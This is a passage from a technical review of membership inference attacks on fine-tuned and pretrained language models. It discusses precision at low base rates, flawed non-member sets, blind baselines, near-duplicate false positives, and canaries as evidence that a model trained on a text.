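In one of their tests, Ilić and colleagues found 46.7% of the AG News members of a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 at an FPR of 1%. Whether a flagged text is probably a member also depends on π, the share of members among the candidates:

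precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attacker runs EZ-MIA on 10,000 candidate texts, of which 100 are members. The attack flags about 47 members and 99 non-members, so only 32% of the flagged texts are members. The table compares EZ-MIA with the plain reference score, which found 3.8% of members for the same model.

| Share of candidates that are members | Precision, EZ-MIA | Precision, plain reference score |
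|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 79% |
| 10% | 84% | 30% |
| 1% | 32% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Nearly all experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An outside attacker rarely knows which row applies. As with LiRA's ratio, the ratio of TPR to FPR (about 47 for EZ-MIA here) only multiplies the attacker's starting odds. An error in the FPR matters as much as an error in the TPR. If the actual FPR were 2%, the 32% would fall to 19%.

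*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a TPR at a low FPR is an average and guarantees nothing about any individual text. One answer is to control the share of false accusations among all accused texts. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) designed a wrapper that adds a guarantee on this share to existing attacks.

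The guarantee is demanding under the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each candidate gets a p-value, which is the share of places in the ranking at or above its own. With 1,000 comparison letters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. With 200 candidates and at most 5% false accusations, the procedure names the top k candidates only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/200. It therefore names either no one or at least four candidates, and to name exactly four, each must rank above all 1,000 comparison letters.

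### Comparison texts of the wrong kind

In the attack on ClinicalBERT, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.662 to 0.812 when the non-members came from i2b2, a different collection of medical notes, instead of the hospital's own held-out notes. On passages of 10 to 20 tokens, it rose from near chance (0.516) to 0.756. The i2b2 notes are harder for this model to predict. The reference score's AUC barely changed (0.900 and 0.881) because the subtraction removes most of the difference in difficulty.

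The wrong comparison texts also shift the threshold. The published precision and recall imply an FPR of about 10% in both tests, so each test had its own threshold. For the loss attack, 39.0% of members passed the i2b2 threshold and 15.6% passed the same-hospital threshold, so the i2b2 threshold is much looser. Interpolating between the published results suggests that roughly a quarter of the hospital's own unseen notes would pass it, but an attacker who had only i2b2 notes would believe that the FPR was 10%. For the reference score, the i2b2 threshold is stricter than the same-hospital threshold and finds fewer members (69.9% against 79.2%).

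A mixture of text types causes similar problems. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, researchers at KTH in Stockholm repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, after replacing some of the stage's 50 billion tokens with their own documents. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to include. The reference model came from the developer's run of the same stage, which was identical apart from the replaced documents. The setting is closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning on a small set, but no other experiment on language models isolates the effect of membership as cleanly at this scale.

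On the main group of 4,832 pairs, the reference score had an AUC of 0.767. With one threshold for all documents, the attack found only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so the model had adapted to arXiv papers in general, and arXiv papers it was not trained on scored highest among the non-members. These papers raised the single threshold to a level that other kinds of text rarely reached. With a separate threshold for each kind, the attack found 16.5% of members. Among members, it found 52.0% of the posts from the question site StackExchange but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. Each of these thresholds is based on few non-members, so these figures are less stable than the 3.8%.

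Averaging over many texts does not help if the comparison texts are of a different kind from the texts being tested. In one experiment, the test compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts. The model had not been trained on either, but the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

### What the name-insertion result measures

The reference score reached an AUC of 0.960 on the ClinicalBERT variant whose training passages began with the patient's name, in a test where only the members had names attached. Checking whether each passage began with a name, without using either model, would have given an AUC close to 1.

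The names also distorted the loss attack, whose AUC on short passages fell to 0.391, which is worse than guessing.

The test can't show whether the target memorised which patient each note belongs to, which would be a serious leak, or only learned that passages start with a name. A control could put the held-out patients' names in front of their passages and score them again. An AUC that stayed near 0.960 would suggest that the target memorised names, while a fall back towards 0.900 would suggest that it learned the format. Without this control, the AUC of 0.960 is not evidence that adding names increases the leak.

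### Test sets assembled after training

The same fault has distorted research on pretrained models, for which outsiders usually have no held-out part of the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided it in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by attacking Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, whose training corpus, the Pile, has an official test split. They ran five attacks, including the loss attack, the neighbour attack and a reference score. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the AUC was as high as 0.717.

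They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia texts with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. On the largest Pythia model, the reference score's AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 and the loss attack's from 0.516 to 0.680. The model was the same, but the newer articles shared fewer phrases with its training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences appeared in that data, compared with more than 30% for the ordinary held-out articles.

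Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much of the published success such differences could explain. Their "blind" attacks use only the text and never query the model. On eight published test sets, the blind attacks did better than the best reported attack on the model. The table shows four of these test sets.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack on the model | Blind attack | What the blind attack used |
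|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | The words in the text |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in the citations |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Short strings, mostly in the preface |

The Gutenberg result shows that small formatting changes can make books added later easy to recognise. The project had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html".

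Meeus and colleagues assembled the arXiv and Gutenberg sets and, according to Das and colleagues, noticed the problem with dates themselves. In a 2024 critique of the field, Meeus and colleagues narrowed the arXiv comparison to papers from the months just before and after the model's cut-off date. Their best attack then found only 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1%, and Das and colleagues still did slightly better. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name for one conference's submissions.

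Das and colleagues recommend evaluating attacks only on models with a random split between training and held-out data. Many fine-tuning studies already do this, because the researchers train the target themselves and hold out part of the same collection. The objection about dates and formats doesn't apply to those studies, but it does apply to the i2b2 and name-insertion tests, and to any outsider who gathers comparison texts later. A blind baseline, which is a classifier given only the words, takes minutes to run. If it can separate the two groups, the attack's AUC partly measures the difference in the texts.

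Duan and colleagues' low AUCs partly reflect pretraining on very large datasets for about one pass, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning. Their finding that members and non-members overlap does apply to fine-tuning, because even a fair random split leaves shared phrases, quotations and near-copies of whole documents in both the training and held-out sets.

### Near-copies in the fine-tuning set

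Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested what happens to a non-member when the fine-tuning set contains a near-copy of it. News sites republish each other's articles with small changes, so the researchers took 200 groups of such articles from the CC-News collection, along with 100 articles without near-copies. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B 128 times, choosing at random which articles to include.

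LiRA's thresholds, set on models trained on neither the article nor a near-copy, were meant to flag 1% of non-members. When the training set contained a near-copy, LiRA flagged 99.7% of non-members. The table gives results for other attacks at an intended FPR of 5%.

| Attack on Pythia-2.8B | Non-members flagged when a near-copy was in the set |
|---|---|
| Loss attack | 88% |
| Neighbour attack | 58% |
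| EZ-MIA | 63% |

The loss attack flagged only 1.2% of the articles without near-copies, so the thresholds were sound. When Liu and colleagues deleted near-copies that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences and retrained the model, the remaining near-copies still caused false alarms more than 90% of the time. Paraphrases with almost no shared wording caused false alarms 10% of the time.

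In effect, the overall FPR is a weighted average:

FPR = (1 − c) × FPR without near-copies + c × FPR with near-copies

Here c is the share of non-members with a near-copy in the fine-tuning set. If c is 5%, and the false positive rate is 99.7% for these texts and 1% for other non-members, the overall rate is 5.9%. A random split contains the natural share of near-copies, so it measures this average correctly, but the average is wrong for almost every individual text. If several of the letting agency's tenants copied the same complaint from an advice website and some of their versions were in the set, a tenant whose version was not would almost certainly be flagged.

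Duan and colleagues had found the opposite on pretrained Pythia. When they replaced one random token in a member, a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members flagged fewer than 1% of the altered copies. A random token makes a text implausible under any model, whereas a republished article reads normally. Pythia had also memorised little of its pretraining data, so a near-copy of a member gained less from memorisation. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones, the share of copies flagged rose to 4.0% on arXiv and 8.2% on Wikipedia.

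Liu and colleagues advise auditors to give no verdict on an exact text when they can't rule out near-copies. The auditor can still report that the model was trained on something very like it, which the scores detect reliably (AUC 0.98 on CC-News). An auditor who knows the near-copies can do better by including them in the reference models' training data, but this requires finding most of them. With eight near-copies in the set, an auditor who accounted for only one had a false positive rate of 70% instead of the intended 5%, and had to account for at least four to bring it close to 5%.

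The difference between a training text and a near-copy of one often doesn't matter to a privacy attacker, since a near-copy of a medical note reveals the same diagnosis. It matters a great deal to someone claiming that a company used a particular document. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor making such a claim before a judge, and the accused company replying that the attack also flags texts that only resemble members.

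### Whether a score can prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave this way if the developer had left the text out. The relevant FPR is therefore the share of models trained without this text that would still give it a high score. Setting a threshold on comparison texts instead controls the share of other texts that score high under this one model.

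A test's false positive rate on other texts may differ from its false positive rate on the text in dispute. In an invented example, a model trained without the text x gives it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, but always gives every other non-member a loss of 1. An accuser who counts any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would find no false positives among the other texts, but would wrongly accuse the developer of training on x half the time.

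Estimating the right FPR would mean training many models without the text. For a large commercial model this is impossible, because outsiders know neither the training set nor the recipe, and training would cost too much anyway. Zhang and colleagues reject the usual substitutes:

- Texts written after the cut-off date differ from the suspect text in other ways, as the blind attacks showed.
- Texts from just before and after the cut-off date are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source long before, so none of them may be members.
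- Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues proposed as non-members, ignore what happens after publication.

Their example for the last point is Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without the books would still assign a higher likelihood to the published version than to one with Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles mention Harry Potter.

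Part of this argument is weaker for fine-tuned models. The base model is often public and fine-tuning takes little compute, so an outsider can train several models without the text and measure how the text scores under them. In the OLMo experiment, a reference run that differed only in the order of the training data kept 92% of the exact reference's advantage over chance. But those two runs used the same data, and an accuser would have to guess the owner's training data. A court that could order the owner to hand over the fine-tuning set could search it for the text directly.

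The Harry Potter problem can also occur in a private dataset. If the agency's reply quotes the tenant's complaint in full, the owner could leave out the complaint but include the reply, and so still train on the tenant's words.

### Random canaries and texts held back at random

Zhang and colleagues' main remedy is to make the randomness real. Before publishing, the author picks a string at random from a large set and adds it to the text, for example a nine-digit number in the page's hidden code. Such a planted string is called a canary. Later, the author scores every possible string, or a large random sample, under the model. If the true one ranks among the top k of N, the author claims that the model trained on it. If the model had not seen it, the true string would be equally likely to take any rank, so

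FPR ≤ k / N

This test applies the counting argument for thresholds to comparison texts that really could have been the suspect text. It needs no reference model and no knowledge of the training set, though the reference score can be used to rank the texts. The author must be able to prove that they chose the string at random, and the string must be meaningless enough that nobody quotes it.

Canaries can give sound evidence that a model was trained on a text, but they can also miss many cases. In the 2022 experiment that planted 50 copies of a six-digit secret among the Enron emails, the GPT-2 with only its last layer trained ranked the secret about 570th out of a million, which would support an accusation with an FPR below 0.06%. The fully fine-tuned GPT-2 ranked it around 380,000th, which is no evidence that it was trained on the secret. Canaries in the hidden code of web pages also fail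 if the developer strips that code before training.

Authors who can't add strings to their texts could hold back real texts at random. The author sorts new texts into similar pairs and publishes one from each pair, chosen by coin toss. If the developer used none of the texts, and publication had no wider effect, the published text should have the higher score in about half of the pairs. Under those assumptions, the probability that it has the higher score in at least 17 of 20 pairs is 0.13%.

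In the OLMo experiment, the inserted document had the higher reference score in 85.4% of pairs. The researchers needed 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the use of a collection at the 5% significance level. They needed 87 when the reference was the checkpoint from just before the training stage, which is more like an ordinary pretrained reference. The held-back documents also protected them from a large error, because unseen arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token from the other papers in the training data, nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own inclusion.

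Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A text's author can generate it with a watermark, a statistical preference for certain words that a model picks up in training. The author can also get the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage. Zhang and colleagues say accusers in lawsuits against AI companies have typically done this, and cite cases against OpenAI, Stability AI and GitHub. Reproduction has few false alarms but misses most training texts. In the largest GPT-2 experiment, the models would almost never have repeated even the documents that LiRA flagged most confidently.

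Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that people increasingly use membership inference as evidence in copyright disputes, but they cited research papers for this, not court records. Such use would give people a reason to manipulate the tests. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant texts on the web that make a test wrongly flag the author's work, and then sue. Someone could also plant texts that hide records a company did use, and so discredit its claim to have trained on data from a minority group.

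These objections are much weaker when owners audit their own models. An owner can hold out texts at random before fine-tuning, retrain without a given text, and search the set for near-copies, and so can measure the FPR. Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound for this purpose and for testing privacy defences. The OLMo researchers recommend that anyone making claims about single documents report the TPR at a low FPR and the precision at a stated share of members.
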